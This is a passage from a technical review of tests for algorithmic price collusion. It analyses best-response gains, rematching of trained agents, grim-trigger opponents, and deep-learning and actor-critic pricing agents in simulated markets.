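| Average missed profit | 0.2% | 17.5% |

The median gain was 16.2 percent and the largest 93.7 percent, so the 2026 average does not come from a few extreme cases. Only 124 agents, or 6 percent, were at an exact best response. There was one pair in which both partners were, compared with about four expected if partners' success were unrelated. In the two-price game, by contrast, partners tended to learn win-stay lose-shift together.

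In the 2020 results, the share of sessions with equilibrium play depended heavily on the final price pattern. It was about two thirds when prices were constant, 29 percent when they followed a two-period cycle, and 2.5 percent when the cycle was longer. The profit gain Δ was 0.854 in the equilibrium sessions and 0.849 overall. If the check was complete, this is a strong argument against the spurious reading, because prices were just as high where neither agent was making a mistake.

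The two studies may divide the forgone earnings by different amounts, but this hardly matters, because an agent that could earn 17.5 percent more is missing about 15 percent of its potential earnings.

### Two readings of the Q-loss

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that both sets of numbers are right but measure different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss is how much an agent could gain by changing its price once, in a state on its usual path, and then returning to its own policy. The pairs would then be like agents A and B, for which no single change from the usual prices is profitable but a plan of several changes is.

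The discount weights add up to 20, so a gain of 17.5 percent requires one-step advantages that average about 0.9 percent along the best plan. The 2020 Q-loss averaged 0.2 percent on the usual path and 1.8 percent over all 225 states. A plan that keeps prices away from their usual levels much of the time could therefore reach the required average.

But the reading conflicts with the appendix, where Calvano and colleagues define the Q-loss as the percentage difference between the actual payoff and the maximum the agent could achieve "by playing a best response to the rival's limit strategy", meaning the rival's frozen policy. This difference is the full best-response gain. The main text also refers to the equation in which the agent chooses the best price in every later period. They also conclude that there is very little scope for exploiting the trained agents, "no matter how smart the opponent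 is", which would follow from a small full loss but not from a small one-step loss.

One phrase in the main text supports the opposite reading. Calvano and colleagues write that fixing the rival's policy produces "a system of linear equations". An equation with a maximum in it isn't linear, but it becomes linear if one also fixes what the agent itself will do later. Assuming that the agent keeps to its learned policy, for example, would give exactly the one-step measure. The phrase is not conclusive, because a standard method for the full problem solves a series of linear systems and improves the policy between them.

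The older discussion-paper version doesn't settle the matter. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues compared the learned Q-values with the theoretical ones for the rival's final strategy. With a learning rate of 0.1, they found equilibrium play in 55 percent of sessions, and in 80 percent with much more exploration. Where agents fell short of equilibrium, a "true best response" would have earned about 1 percent more. The wording again suggests a full best response, but the market and the stopping rule were different. Comparing learned with theoretical Q-values also mixes errors in choosing a price with errors in estimating its value, since an agent can choose the right price and still estimate its value wrongly.

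The size of the 2020 losses fits the one-step reading somewhat better. If both agents charge 1.776 and one makes the best possible cut for one period, it gains 0.0312, which is only 0.48 percent of its discounted profit even if its partner doesn't react at all. Across the learning rates and exploration speeds that Calvano and colleagues tried, the average Q-loss on the usual path was mostly below 0.5 percent and never above 1.2 percent. One would expect losses of this size from missing a single cut. But agents that were close to optimal would also have small losses, and Calvano and colleagues attribute many of the losses to agents rounding their ideal price in the wrong direction on the price grid.

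The choice between the two readings matters less for subgame perfection. By the one-step deviation principle, both give the same yes-or-no answer if the evaluator checks every state, and the agents in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study almost never passed. The study also counted the states in which both agents played a best response. The share ranged from roughly 5 to 30 percent, depending on the learning parameters, whereas two agents choosing among 15 prices at random would both play a best response in about 0.4 percent of states. Off the usual path, the trained policies were therefore far from both random and optimal.

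If the check covered only single-step deviations from the usual path, 50.5 percent is an upper limit on the share of sessions in Nash equilibrium, and the true share could be close to zero.

### Whether training explains the gap

The 2026 study's fixed training budget and random restarts might explain part of the gap. The restarts probably had little direct effect on what the agents learned about unusual states, since there were only about 200 restarts for 225 states.

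The five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained under the 2020 stopping rule still had an average gain of 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to measure the effect of the training.

Five pairs are enough for a comparison with the 2020 result. In the 2020 paper, the Q-loss on the usual path had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across sessions, so an average over five sessions should typically lie within about 0.2 points of the true mean. If the 2020 figure measured the full gain from deviating, five similar pairs would almost never average 10.4 percent instead of 0.2. Chance and the stopping rule can't explain the gap. Either the 2020 calculation covered less than its definition suggests, or the programs differ in some way that neither paper describes.

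The first explanation seems more likely, but it is not established. It would be easy to test, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained Q-tables, and Calvano and colleagues have deposited their simulation programs as *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (2020). Someone could calculate the one-step loss and the full gain for the same frozen policies. The two results would agree if the 2026 pairs had a one-step loss of a few tenths of a percent on their usual path.

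### What the profitable plans must look like

Even if the agents failed to notice that they could undercut each other, that alone can't explain a gain of 17.5 percent for a typical pair. The 2026 agents charged about 1.775 on average. If both agents charge 1.776 and one never reacts, the other's best option is to charge 1.621 forever, which is a gain of 9.7 percent. An agent could gain 17.5 percent from a passive partner only if the pair normally charged about 1.88.

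So in many pairs the best plan probably also leads the partner into states where it charges more than usual. This is plausible because the learned policies are erratic away from the usual prices, and an optimizer can search all 225 states for a cycle in which the partner keeps charging high prices when undercutting is most profitable.

The profitable deviation that an agent misses may be a complicated sequence that works only against one particular table. An agent that found it would not necessarily push prices toward the competitive level, and its partner might even charge more than before. This further weakens the explanation that the agents never try to deviate. An evaluator should therefore report the prices along the best plan as well as the gain.

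Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete, genuine for a one-period cut but spurious for the optimal deviation. That is a fair description of the incentives, but it leaves open whether the partner's responses would deter simpler plans that a competitor would be far more likely to try, such as a moderate permanent cut.

### How large a gain should count

No Q-learner solves this problem exactly, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the test demanding. They use it to measure how much profit the agents miss, and don't require that amount to be zero. Besides the average gain, an evaluator should report the share of pairs that could gain more than 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 percent.

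Two thresholds can be derived from the market. For agents at 1.776, a single price cut that draws no response gains about 0.5 percent, so an agent whose best deviation gains less than that is missing very little. Permanently undercutting a passive partner gains about 10 percent. If an agent's best deviation gains that much, it is at least as profitable as it would be against a partner that never responded. The average gain in the five retrained pairs is close to this second threshold, whereas the profitable deviations in Frick's simulations typically gained hundredths of a percent, which is negligible by either standard.

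Since a real rival would not find every plan, the evaluator can also calculate the gain for restricted sets of plans:

| Plans allowed | Number of alternatives per agent | What a positive gain means |
|---|---|---|
| One different price, once | 14 | The agent misses a simple price change |
| One price forever | 15 | A rival with a fixed price could exploit the partner |
| Any plan | All | Some strategy could exploit the partner |

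The counts are for a pair at constant prices. A pair that fails in the first two rows has a much more serious flaw than one that fails only in the third, even if the gains are equal. The evaluator could also let an ordinary Q-learner train against the frozen partner and record how long it takes to find a better policy. If the learner needs millions of periods, the gain has little practical importance.

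All these numbers depend on the partner staying frozen. If it resumed learning, it would start revising its estimates as soon as the exploitation lowered its profit, and the agent might not collect the full gain.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the best price given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about prices it no longer tries. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's price would have to be the best one given what its partner would actually do.

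Firm 2 in the CCDC and CDCC pair illustrates the difference. At (C,C), its Q-value for C has settled at the correct value of 6.75. Suppose its Q-value for D is still at the starting value of 5.908, while the true value, if firm 2 continues optimally, is 7.36. A greedy agent then keeps choosing C and never corrects its estimate for D, so the pair is in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that play win-stay lose-shift may have an equally inaccurate estimate for D, but C is still the better choice for them because the true value of D is 6.67.

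In the example with three prices, a single wrong estimate keeps A from finding the profitable plan. After a cut, A values its position at 6.61 because it expects to charge 1.925 in that state. The cut then seems to be worth 0.4117 + 0.95 × 6.61 = 6.69, less than 6.75. If A learned that 1.4729 is the better price there, the value of that state would rise to 6.71, and the cut would be worth 6.79. An agent may therefore have tried the cut many times, and correctly estimated its value given what it did next, without discovering that the cut is the first step of a profitable plan.

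The concept explains why mistakes can last, but it does not predict high prices, because almost any price, including the competitive one, can be self-confirming if beliefs about the alternatives are pessimistic enough. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer it as an interpretation, not a theorem. An evaluator can test it by comparing each stored Q-value with the true value from the dynamic program.

An agent can also pass the exact test without having learned to punish anything. Suppose two agents charge 1.776 whenever both charged it in the previous period, and in every other state still charge 1.583, the greedy choice in the standard starting table. Each earns a discounted total of 6.45. If one agent departs from 1.776, its partner will charge 1.583 from then on, so the deviating agent can earn at most 0.3535 once and 0.2699 per period afterwards, for a discounted total of 5.48. Neither agent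 has a profitable deviation at the usual prices, so the pair is in Nash equilibrium, even though the response that deters a price cut is left over from the starting table and was not learned in training.

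## Testing agents against opponents they did not train with

Forced price cuts, policy maps and best-response calculations all examine an agent alongside its training partner. The two policies determine which of the 225 states occur, so the agents mostly face situations they practised together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this an in-sample measurement, like judging a statistical model on the data used to fit it. Good results could come from a rule that each agent would apply to any competitor, or from two tables that work only with each other.

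Experimental economists have a similar problem with people, and address it by comparing "partners", who play the same person throughout, with "strangers", who play someone new each round. Rematching trained agents with opponents they did not train with allows the same comparison.

### The procedure

1. Train many pairs in separate sessions that differ only in the random seed.
2. Freeze the policies and record each pair's long-run prices.
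3. Pair an agent from one session with an agent from another.
4. Let the new pair play from all 225 starting states and average the long-run prices.
5. Evaluate the co-trained pairs in the same way and compare.
6. Switch learning back on in the new pairs, and record how prices develop and how long they take to settle.

With learning off, the comparison measures what the policies can do on arrival. With learning on, it also measures how fast the agents adapt.

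The starting state can decide the result. In the two-price game, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger each sustain the high price, C, with a copy of themselves. If an agent playing one rule meets an agent playing the other and both charged C last period, they keep charging C forever. From any of the other three states, the grim trigger agent soon charges D permanently while its opponent alternates between C and D. The grim trigger agent then earns 0.295 per period on average, and its opponent earns 0.170.

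### Results from 2020 to 2026

To find out whether firms could train pricing software before using it, Calvano and colleagues (2020) paired their trained agents with new opponents. They switched exploration off but left learning on. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and they concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". At first the agents kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. Profits then rose quickly, and the agents settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before. When exploration was turned back on, the gain returned to its original level. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery at roughly 40,000 rounds.

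The fast recovery does not by itself show that agents bring something useful from their first session, because the training times are not quite comparable. In the original sessions, the agents could not settle until random exploration had almost ended, which takes more than a million periods however quickly they learn. The rematched agents did not explore at all. A better control would be untrained agents that also start without exploration. If they took much longer than the rematched agents to reach high prices, the earlier training must have helped.

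The recovery is also slow. Den Boer and colleagues object that it comes after the 165 periods that account for nearly all of a firm's discounted profit. The recovered profit gain also doesn't show whether the new pairs punish price cuts. An evaluator could test this by forcing one agent to cut its price.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran the test with learning off, using the 2020 market with 20 prices instead of 15. Agents paired across sessions that differed only in the seed played the one-period equilibrium on average. Eschenbaum and co-authors attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the policies had adapted to the particular opponent in training. Further learning restored collusion, with or without exploration, but only in the environment where that learning took place. Repeating the process across several environments did not produce policies that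 worked in all of them.

They also found that high prices survived a change of opponent when each agent could observe only its own last price. Once its policy is frozen, such an agent follows the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so it charges a new opponent as much as it charged its training partner and cannot punish a price cut. Passing the rematching test therefore does not show that an agent has learned to punish price cuts. An agent that always charges C in the two-price game would also pass.

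Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the largest test with learning turned off, using the policies from their other experiments. The average price index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 in pairs that had trained together to 0.134 in 2,000 random rematches. In 7.4 percent of the rematches, the average price was below the competitive price. Luo and co-authors likewise found that if neither adapts, two independently trained Q-learners can earn less than competitive firms would.

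The 2020 and 2026 results are closer than they look. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and if two agents both charge that price constantly, their profit gain is 0.22, close to the 20 percent measured in 2020. But few rematched pairs behave this way. Their prices clustered at the bottom of the grid and in a wide band above it, and varied so much that a forced price cut had no visible effect on the average.

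Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether agents that had not trained together failed because they had settled on different prices. They matched agents from different pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. They conclude that the agents lack a shared way of returning to the high price.

This seems right, but it makes the choice of starting states important. If two agents have each settled with their original partners on the same constant high price for both firms, each will charge that price again whenever both charged it last period. The new pair would therefore stay at the high price if it started there. The low average means that new pairs rarely reach the high price from other states, but it is little evidence of whether they could keep it. An evaluator should also start such pairs at their shared price and then force one agent to cut its price.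 If the other agent's response makes the cut unprofitable, that part of its rule still works with a new partner.

### Overfitting to training partners

Researchers in multi-agent learning had already measured this problem in very different games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure called joint policy correlation. They repeat the same experiment several times with different seeds and pair every first player with every second player. The average rewards form a square table in which the diagonal contains the co-trained pairs and the other cells contain strangers. If D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

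$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

One test used a version of laser tag in which two agents move around a map and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, agents earned an average of 30.44 with opponents they had trained with and 20.03 with opponents they had not, a loss of 34.2 percent. The loss was 62.5 and 71.7 percent on two other maps, where the agents could observe less of their surroundings. In a game where agents collect apples and cannot tag each other, the loss was 0.3 percent, presumably because the agents had no need to coordinate.

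These losses are not directly comparable with the 80 percent in the pricing market, because the size of a proportional loss depends on where the scale starts. In the 2020 experiment, profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.20, a loss of 76 percent. Profit itself fell from about 0.320 to 0.246 per period, a loss of 23 percent, because even competitive firms earn 0.2229. An evaluator should report both figures.

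Lanctot and colleagues also reduced the problem by training each agent against a mixture of opponents' policies instead of a single partner. The losses on the three laser tag maps fell to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 percent. Overfitting therefore depends partly on how researchers train their agents, and pricing agents that fail against opponents they did not train with might do better after more varied training.

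#### Changing partners during training

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested how changing training partners affects prices. They randomly assigned agents to keep one partner throughout training or to switch partners repeatedly within a group of four. The agents had a small language model attached, but a Q-table set their prices. Keeping the same partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27, and the effect was positive in all twenty comparisons. Simpler agents with only a Q-table showed the same effect in 25 further sets of runs.

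The effect also appeared when the agents could not observe their rival's prices. Those agents could not recognize a price cut, let alone punish one, so the effect in their case cannot be explained by a lasting partnership giving them time to learn each other's punishments. Their advantage over agents with changing partners lasted until the end of training. When agents could observe prices, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero by then. Arslan and co-authors consider coupled estimates a possible explanation.

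They also paired trained agents with opponents the agents had not trained with. The agents did worse, but Arslan and colleagues point out that the test cannot distinguish adaptation to one partner from a general drop in performance against any new opponent. A new opponent may lead an agent into states it rarely encountered in training, even if the agent learned nothing specific to its old partner. The same uncertainty applies to the losses in the 2020 market.

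### Scripted opponents

An opponent from another training session is also poorly trained for the match, so either agent may have caused a bad result. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by writing the opponent's rule by hand. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each of their 2,048 agents against nine such rules and found an average price index of 0.155. The average ranged from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The index must refer to the trained agent's own price, since the average of both prices would be much higher against a rival charging the monopoly price.

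Neither of these two rivals ever responds to the agent's prices, so the best reply is to undercut the monopoly pricer and to price competitively against the other. A low index against them is therefore not a sign of failure. An index of 0.22 corresponds to a price of about 1.57, which would earn an agent 0.402 per period against the monopoly pricer, out of a possible 0.412. The test is informative only against opponents that reward high prices, and the agents did not keep their prices high against those either.

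#### The grim-trigger test

Grim trigger is such an opponent, but the test works only if play starts at the cooperative price. In a random starting state, somebody has usually already departed from that price, so a grim-trigger rival charges the competitive price from the first period on. It then behaves exactly like a rival that always charges the competitive price, so treating the two alike is no evidence that an agent ignores threats.

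Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore set the previous prices of both firms to the cooperative price and let each agent play for 50 periods. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents, or 77 percent, undercut the rival and set off the permanent punishment. None of these agents returned to cooperation. Four of five agents trained under the 2020 stopping rule did the same.

Undercutting a rival that defends the monopoly price is a mistake, because it lowers an agent's total discounted profit from 6.75 to at most about 4.65. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

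One reason to think this conclusion is too strong is that the agents remember only the last period's prices. If a grim trigger and a rival that always charges the monopoly price both start at that price, the agent is in the same state against both and must make the same choice. It should undercut the monopoly pricer but not the grim trigger, so no frozen policy with this memory can choose correctly against both.

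The other reason is that most of the agents that undercut the rival probably did so from an unfamiliar state. If an agent and its partner had settled on constant prices and the test started from those prices, the frozen agent would keep charging its usual price and the rival would keep cooperating. This argument does not apply to the roughly 40 percent of trained pairs that ended in a price cycle. But even if every agent from those pairs undercut the rival, at least another 37 percent of all agents must have undercut it from prices they did not normally charge. An agent that plays grim trigger at 1.776 would fail in the same way against a grim trigger at 1.925, because it would treat the higher price as a departure and respond with a low one.

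The test does show convincingly that most agents cannot cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent that tries to keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a trained Q-learner likewise did not respond when an opponent tried to initiate cooperation, whether the Q-learner's policy was frozen or it kept learning.

### What a failed rematch shows

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take the collapse as evidence against a punishment mechanism. They treat deterrence as a property of the individual agent, so an agent that has learned a rule for punishing price cuts should also apply it to a new opponent. If the agent stops coordinating when its partner is replaced, they conclude that it had learned a convention specific to that pair. This is a natural standard for anyone who wants to inspect one firm's software without knowing which competitors it will face.

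However, an equilibrium is also a property of a pair. For example, two pairs of agents could play the full-market version of win-stay lose-shift, in which an agent charges a high price if both firms charged that price or both charged 1.466 last period, and otherwise charges 1.466. The high price is 1.776 in one pair and 1.738, the next price down, in the other. Both pairs are in subgame perfect equilibrium, punish price cuts, and return to high prices from every state. Their price indices are 0.67 and 0.59, respectively.

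If an evaluator swaps their partners, one agent charges 1.776 and the other 1.738. Each treats the other's price as a departure, so both charge 1.466 in the next period. They then return to their own high prices, and the cycle repeats forever. The index drops to 0.31, even though both agents have a working punishment rule. If they used grim triggers at the same two high prices, the first mismatch would start permanent punishment, and the index would be about zero. A one-step difference on the price grid is enough to cause a collapse as large as the one in the experiments.

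This example alone does not explain the 2026 result, since agents that were used to the same price also failed. But two rules can also differ in their low price or in which prices they treat as a signal to start again, and with 225 states there are a great many possible differences. The two-price game has far fewer. If two agents from different sessions have both learned win-stay lose-shift in that game, they will return to the high price from every state. The same is true of the best two-firm agents in Werner's six-price market, which had all learned the same rule.

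A failed rematch is therefore strong evidence that the agents did not learn a rule that they carry to new opponents, which is the claim in the ladder that rematching tests. It is weak evidence about whether they punished price cuts in their original pairs. Whether a price cut was profitable in those pairs depends only on the original partner's policy, so researchers have to test it with that partner.

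Some Q-learners appear to have more robust rules. Luo and co-authors calculated a best response to each trained policy and measured both sides' profits. With some Q-learning policies, both sides earned high profits, so the policy could sustain cooperation even with an opponent that optimized against it. Policies trained with the bandit algorithm UCB had colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable, meaning that the best response earned much more than the trained agent. Yet the study found no evidence of credible threats in the trained pairs, so a policy can be robust to a best response without being subgame perfect.

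### Choosing the algorithm

A firm doesn't have to give its competitor a Q-learner to play against, and the competitor may prefer different software. Den Boer and colleagues tested this with Exp3, an algorithm that keeps a running score for each price and chooses prices with higher scores more often. After each period it updates the scores using

$$\hat X_p = 1 - \frac{1-\pi}{P_p}\ \text{ for the price it charged}, \qquad \hat X_p = 1\ \text{ for every other price}$$

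where π is the profit, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1, and P is the probability with which the algorithm chose the price. Dividing by P gives more weight to the result of a rarely chosen price, so that on average the score reflects what each price really earns. Exp3 has no memory of what the rival charged in any particular period. It comes with a guaranteed limit on the firm's regret, whatever the rival does.

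Den Boer and colleagues let the two algorithms play each other from the start of learning, 1,000 times for each combination. They scored each firm by its total discounted profit, on a scale where 0 is permanent competition and 1 is permanent monopoly pricing.

| Discount factor | Both use Q-learning | Exp3 against Q-learning | Q-learning against Exp3 | Both use Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
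| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

At a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm that switches from Q-learning to Exp3 raises its score from 0.49 to 0.62, while its rival's falls to 0.26. If the rival also switches, its score rises to 0.37. The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses, but both would do better if both kept Q-learning. At a discount factor of 0.95 the choice hardly matters, because by the time either algorithm has learned, profits are too heavily discounted to affect the score much.

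The table is weaker evidence about collusion than it may look. The scores cover the periods that account for all but 0.1 percent of possible profits, which is 84,516 periods at a discount factor of 0.9999. Exploration fades so slowly that the Q-learner still chooses its price at random at least 71 percent of the time throughout. Its score of 0.49 against another Q-learner is almost exactly what random pricing would earn. Exp3 is therefore exploiting an agent that is mostly experimenting, and the result does not show how it would do against a Q-learner that had finished training. Den Boer and colleagues count losses during training as part of the cost of using the algorithm.

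Luo and co-authors assume the opposite, that training is free and takes place before the firms meet. Each firm then chooses a type of trained policy and a rule for updating it during a limited period of play. When the firms had equal costs, Luo and co-authors found at least one equilibrium with collusive outcomes for each algorithm they studied, including Q-learning. Q-learners colluded less when the period of play was shorter or when they started with pessimistic estimates, and unequal costs reduced collusion substantially.

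The two studies therefore answer different questions about the same choice. A firm that must train its software on real customers has good reason to avoid Q-learning. A firm that can choose among finished policies might reasonably pick a collusive one if its competitors choose from a similar set. But competitors may have better options. Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Abada and co-authors that more advanced algorithms outperform Q-learning and do not collude.

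## Applying the tests to neural networks and language models

A Q-table with 225 states is unusually easy to examine, because an evaluator can list every price it would set. A neural network computes a price from whatever past prices it receives, including ones that never came up in training. A language model's price also depends on its instructions, the history in its prompt and any notes it has written for itself. The tests carry over to such agents to different degrees:

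| Test | Neural network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forced price cut | Works as before | Works if the evaluator also copies the agent's history and notes |
| Rematching | Works as before | Works, but the evaluator must decide which history and notes the agent keeps |
| Best-response gain | A newly trained opponent gives a lower bound | The same, at a much higher cost |
| Attractors | Only from a sample of starting prices | Only from a sample of histories, with some randomness in every reply |

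### Replacing the exact calculations

Without a table, an evaluator has to estimate the best-response gain by training a fresh agent against the frozen partner. No learned policy can earn more than the best possible one, so this estimate never exceeds the true gain. If the fresh agent finds no profitable plan, there may still be one that both it and the original agent missed.

An experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* shows that a learner can miss a profitable strategy. A small language model trained against a scripted rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. The rival stopped undercutting for ten periods if the model responded with a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the rival's price. Early in an episode, starting a war would have earned more than matching the cut, by about one period's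 competitive profit. The model did not learn this in any of its nine training runs, because in each run it tried a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. Q-learners with tables learned it in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the model, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

The model did learn to wage price wars when the experimenters replaced one response in ten with a war and let it learn from the result. An evaluator can likewise improve the estimate by making the fresh agent try simple plans, such as a permanent price cut. Using several learning methods and keeping the highest profit also helps. The evaluator can first test the method on the Q-tables of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, where nearly every pair has a known gain. A method that finds no gains there is too weak to rule them out for a neural network.

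For neural networks, the evaluator has to look for attractors by sampling starting states. If a share b of starting states leads to a second attractor, k random starts all miss it with probability (1 − b)^k. If 300 random starts all end at the same prices, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that b is below 1 percent. Even a very small share could matter if it includes the prices that follow a price cut, so the evaluator should also start from those prices.

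### Actor-critic agents with continuous prices

Frick studied soft actor-critic agents in the 2020 market. Each agent has two neural networks. The actor takes last period's two prices and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the agent draws its next price. The critic estimates how valuable each price is. Unlike in a Q-table, learning about one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each, compared with a million or more for Q-learners. If prices change every hour, 50,000 periods is still about six years.

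The average profit gain at the end was about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that Frick gives for random pricing, so the profits alone are not evidence that the agents learned to collude.

For the forced deviation test, Frick froze the actors and let both agents charge their mean prices for 50 periods. One agent then cut its price to the static best response for one period, and Frick tracked that agent's profits for 100 periods, starting with the cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases.

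#### What the 36 percent counts

Frick's results table pools both agents' deviations from every session, so the 36 percent is a share of about 200 individual deviations, not of simulations as stated in the abstract. The reported 95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 43 percent, also has the width expected from 200 observations rather than 100. If the two agents' results were independent, then in about 13 percent of sessions neither agent would have gained.

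The share was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Price cuts are also unprofitable under competition, so passing the test is a sign of collusion only in sessions with high prices. Frick found that agents that passed tended to be in sessions with higher profits, but the correlation was only 0.20.

Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83 percent were still unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods. That is about 30 percent of all the deviations tested.

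#### How large the profitable deviations were

The median gain across all deviations was 0.003 percent and the mean 0.06 percent. Profitable deviations typically gained hundredths of a percent, which may not be negligible because Frick averages the effect of a one-period price cut over 100 periods.

Two agents with a profit gain of 30 percent charge about 1.56. If one cuts its price to 1.51 and the other doesn't respond, the first earns about 0.9 percent more in that period, or 0.009 percent more averaged over 100 periods. We would therefore expect gains of this size without any punishment. They are not comparable with the average best-response gain of 17.5 percent among Q-learners, because that gain comes from plans that continue forever. An agent that permanently undercut an unresponsive rival at these prices would gain the full 0.9 percent, which is still modest, mainly because prices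 are not far above the competitive level.

#### Judging agents that do not discount

Frick's agents maximize their average profit per period, without discounting future profit. One reason is that when periods are short, even a discount factor as high as 0.99 per half hour makes a profit one year away practically worthless. Another is that maximizing discounted profit is not a well-defined problem for a network that cannot represent every possible policy.

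This makes the deviation test harder to interpret. A one-period cut that ends with a return to the old prices does not change the long-run average, whether or not the rival punishes it, so the evaluator has to judge the agents by a standard they were not trained on. The 36 percent figure appears to rest on undiscounted profits over 100 periods. Frick also calculates gains with a discount factor of 0.95, to compare the agents with Q-learning, but concedes this is not entirely fair to them. A lower discount factor would make more cuts profitable.

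An evaluator can report the result for several discount factors and also test permanent price cuts, which affect the long-run average. A cut also affects this average if it moves the pair to a different attractor. In one session that Frick maps in detail, the agents returned to their high price after small deviations but moved to a price near the competitive level after larger ones.

#### Possible artifacts

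In the sessions that passed the test, the rival lowered its price for one period, and the two agents then gradually raised their prices together. Frick's price plots include only these sessions, so they show what a successful punishment looks like but not how common it is. About a fifth of the simulations with profitable deviations had the same pattern, but the punishment was too weak to deter the deviation.

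Control runs should vary two features of the training. First, each agent can store up to 100,000 past periods to learn from, but a session has only 50,000, so even the last updates use experience from the beginning, when the rival followed a very different policy. Second, the critic's estimates start near 10, far above any profit in this market. Such optimistic initialization produced spurious collusion among Q-learners, although it may do less harm in a network that corrects many estimates at once. Frick reports that punishment persists under large changes in the learning settings, but the share of sessions that pass varies.

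Another method, proximal policy optimization, reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. It earned the highest profits, but it was also the clearest case of spurious collusion because its agents charged high prices whatever their rival did.

### Interpreting a network and testing a countermeasure

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) makes a network easier to interpret by limiting what it can observe. The agents use a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Each agent observes its own price level, its rival's price level, the direction of the rival's latest price movement and how long that movement has lasted. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 states. Each agent chooses one of six moves relative to the rival's last price, ranging from four grid steps below it to three above.

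After a million periods of training, 100 pairs charged an average of 1.646, a CI of 0.38. An evaluator can list the network's choice in all 375 states. But the next state depends on the exact prices of the last eight periods, so the list isn't enough to map every transition between states.

#### Responses to price changes

Banerjee first changed the rival's price by two or three grid steps and held it there for five periods.

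| Change in the rival's price | Change in the agent's price, in grid steps |
|---|---|
| Up 3 steps | +0.84 |
| Up 2 steps | +1.27 |
| Down 2 steps | −0.73 |
| Down 3 steps | −0.94 |

Banerjee interprets this as punishing cuts and accommodating rises, which makes more economic sense than punishing both, as the Q-learners did. However, the agents set their prices relative to the rival's, so some following is built in. An agent that always matched its rival would follow every change in full, and one that picked its moves at random would do so on average. The trained agents lowered their prices by only about a third of the rival's cut. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a firm maximizing only current profit in this kind of market would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut. The agents' responses are therefore too weak to count as evidence of punishment.

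#### Separating the gain from the later loss

The second test was more informative. Banerjee started both agents at the same high price, forced one to cut its price by three grid steps, and then let both follow their policies. Banerjee repeated this for each agent in 100 pairs at four starting prices, for a total of 800 deviations. On average, the cut earned an extra 0.042 at once but cost 0.288 later, for a net loss of 0.246. Banerjee identifies the later loss as how punishment sustains high prices.

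This is better evidence than the direction of the price changes because it shows that the cut lowers profit. But Banerjee chose the starting prices, so the result doesn't show whether a cut would be profitable at the prices each pair had settled on.

#### Protecting the firm that undercuts

If fear of punishment keeps prices high, protecting a firm that undercuts should lower them. Banerjee tested this with an order book, through which buyers commit half of total demand for five periods to a seller that offers a price at least three grid steps below the recent average. That seller keeps these customers even if its rival retaliates. The agents cannot observe the order book, only its effect on their profits.

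Agents that trained with the order book charged an average of 1.565, which closed 47 percent of the gap between the original price and the competitive price. The forced cut now produced a net gain of 0.567. When both prices had been high and steady, the network's preferred move was a cut in 47 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent without the order book. When one seller's cost was 1.2 instead of 1, the order book still closed 36 percent of the gap.

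Changing the supposed cause of high prices and retraining the agents is a stronger test than observing more responses. But the order book also rewards undercutting when the rival does nothing, so it could lower prices among agents that had merely failed to discover profitable cuts. An evaluator could check this by adding the order book to a market of agents with a discount factor of zero and optimistic starting values. If their prices fell as much, the original drop would not be evidence that punishment had kept prices high.

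### Language models and their own sources of error

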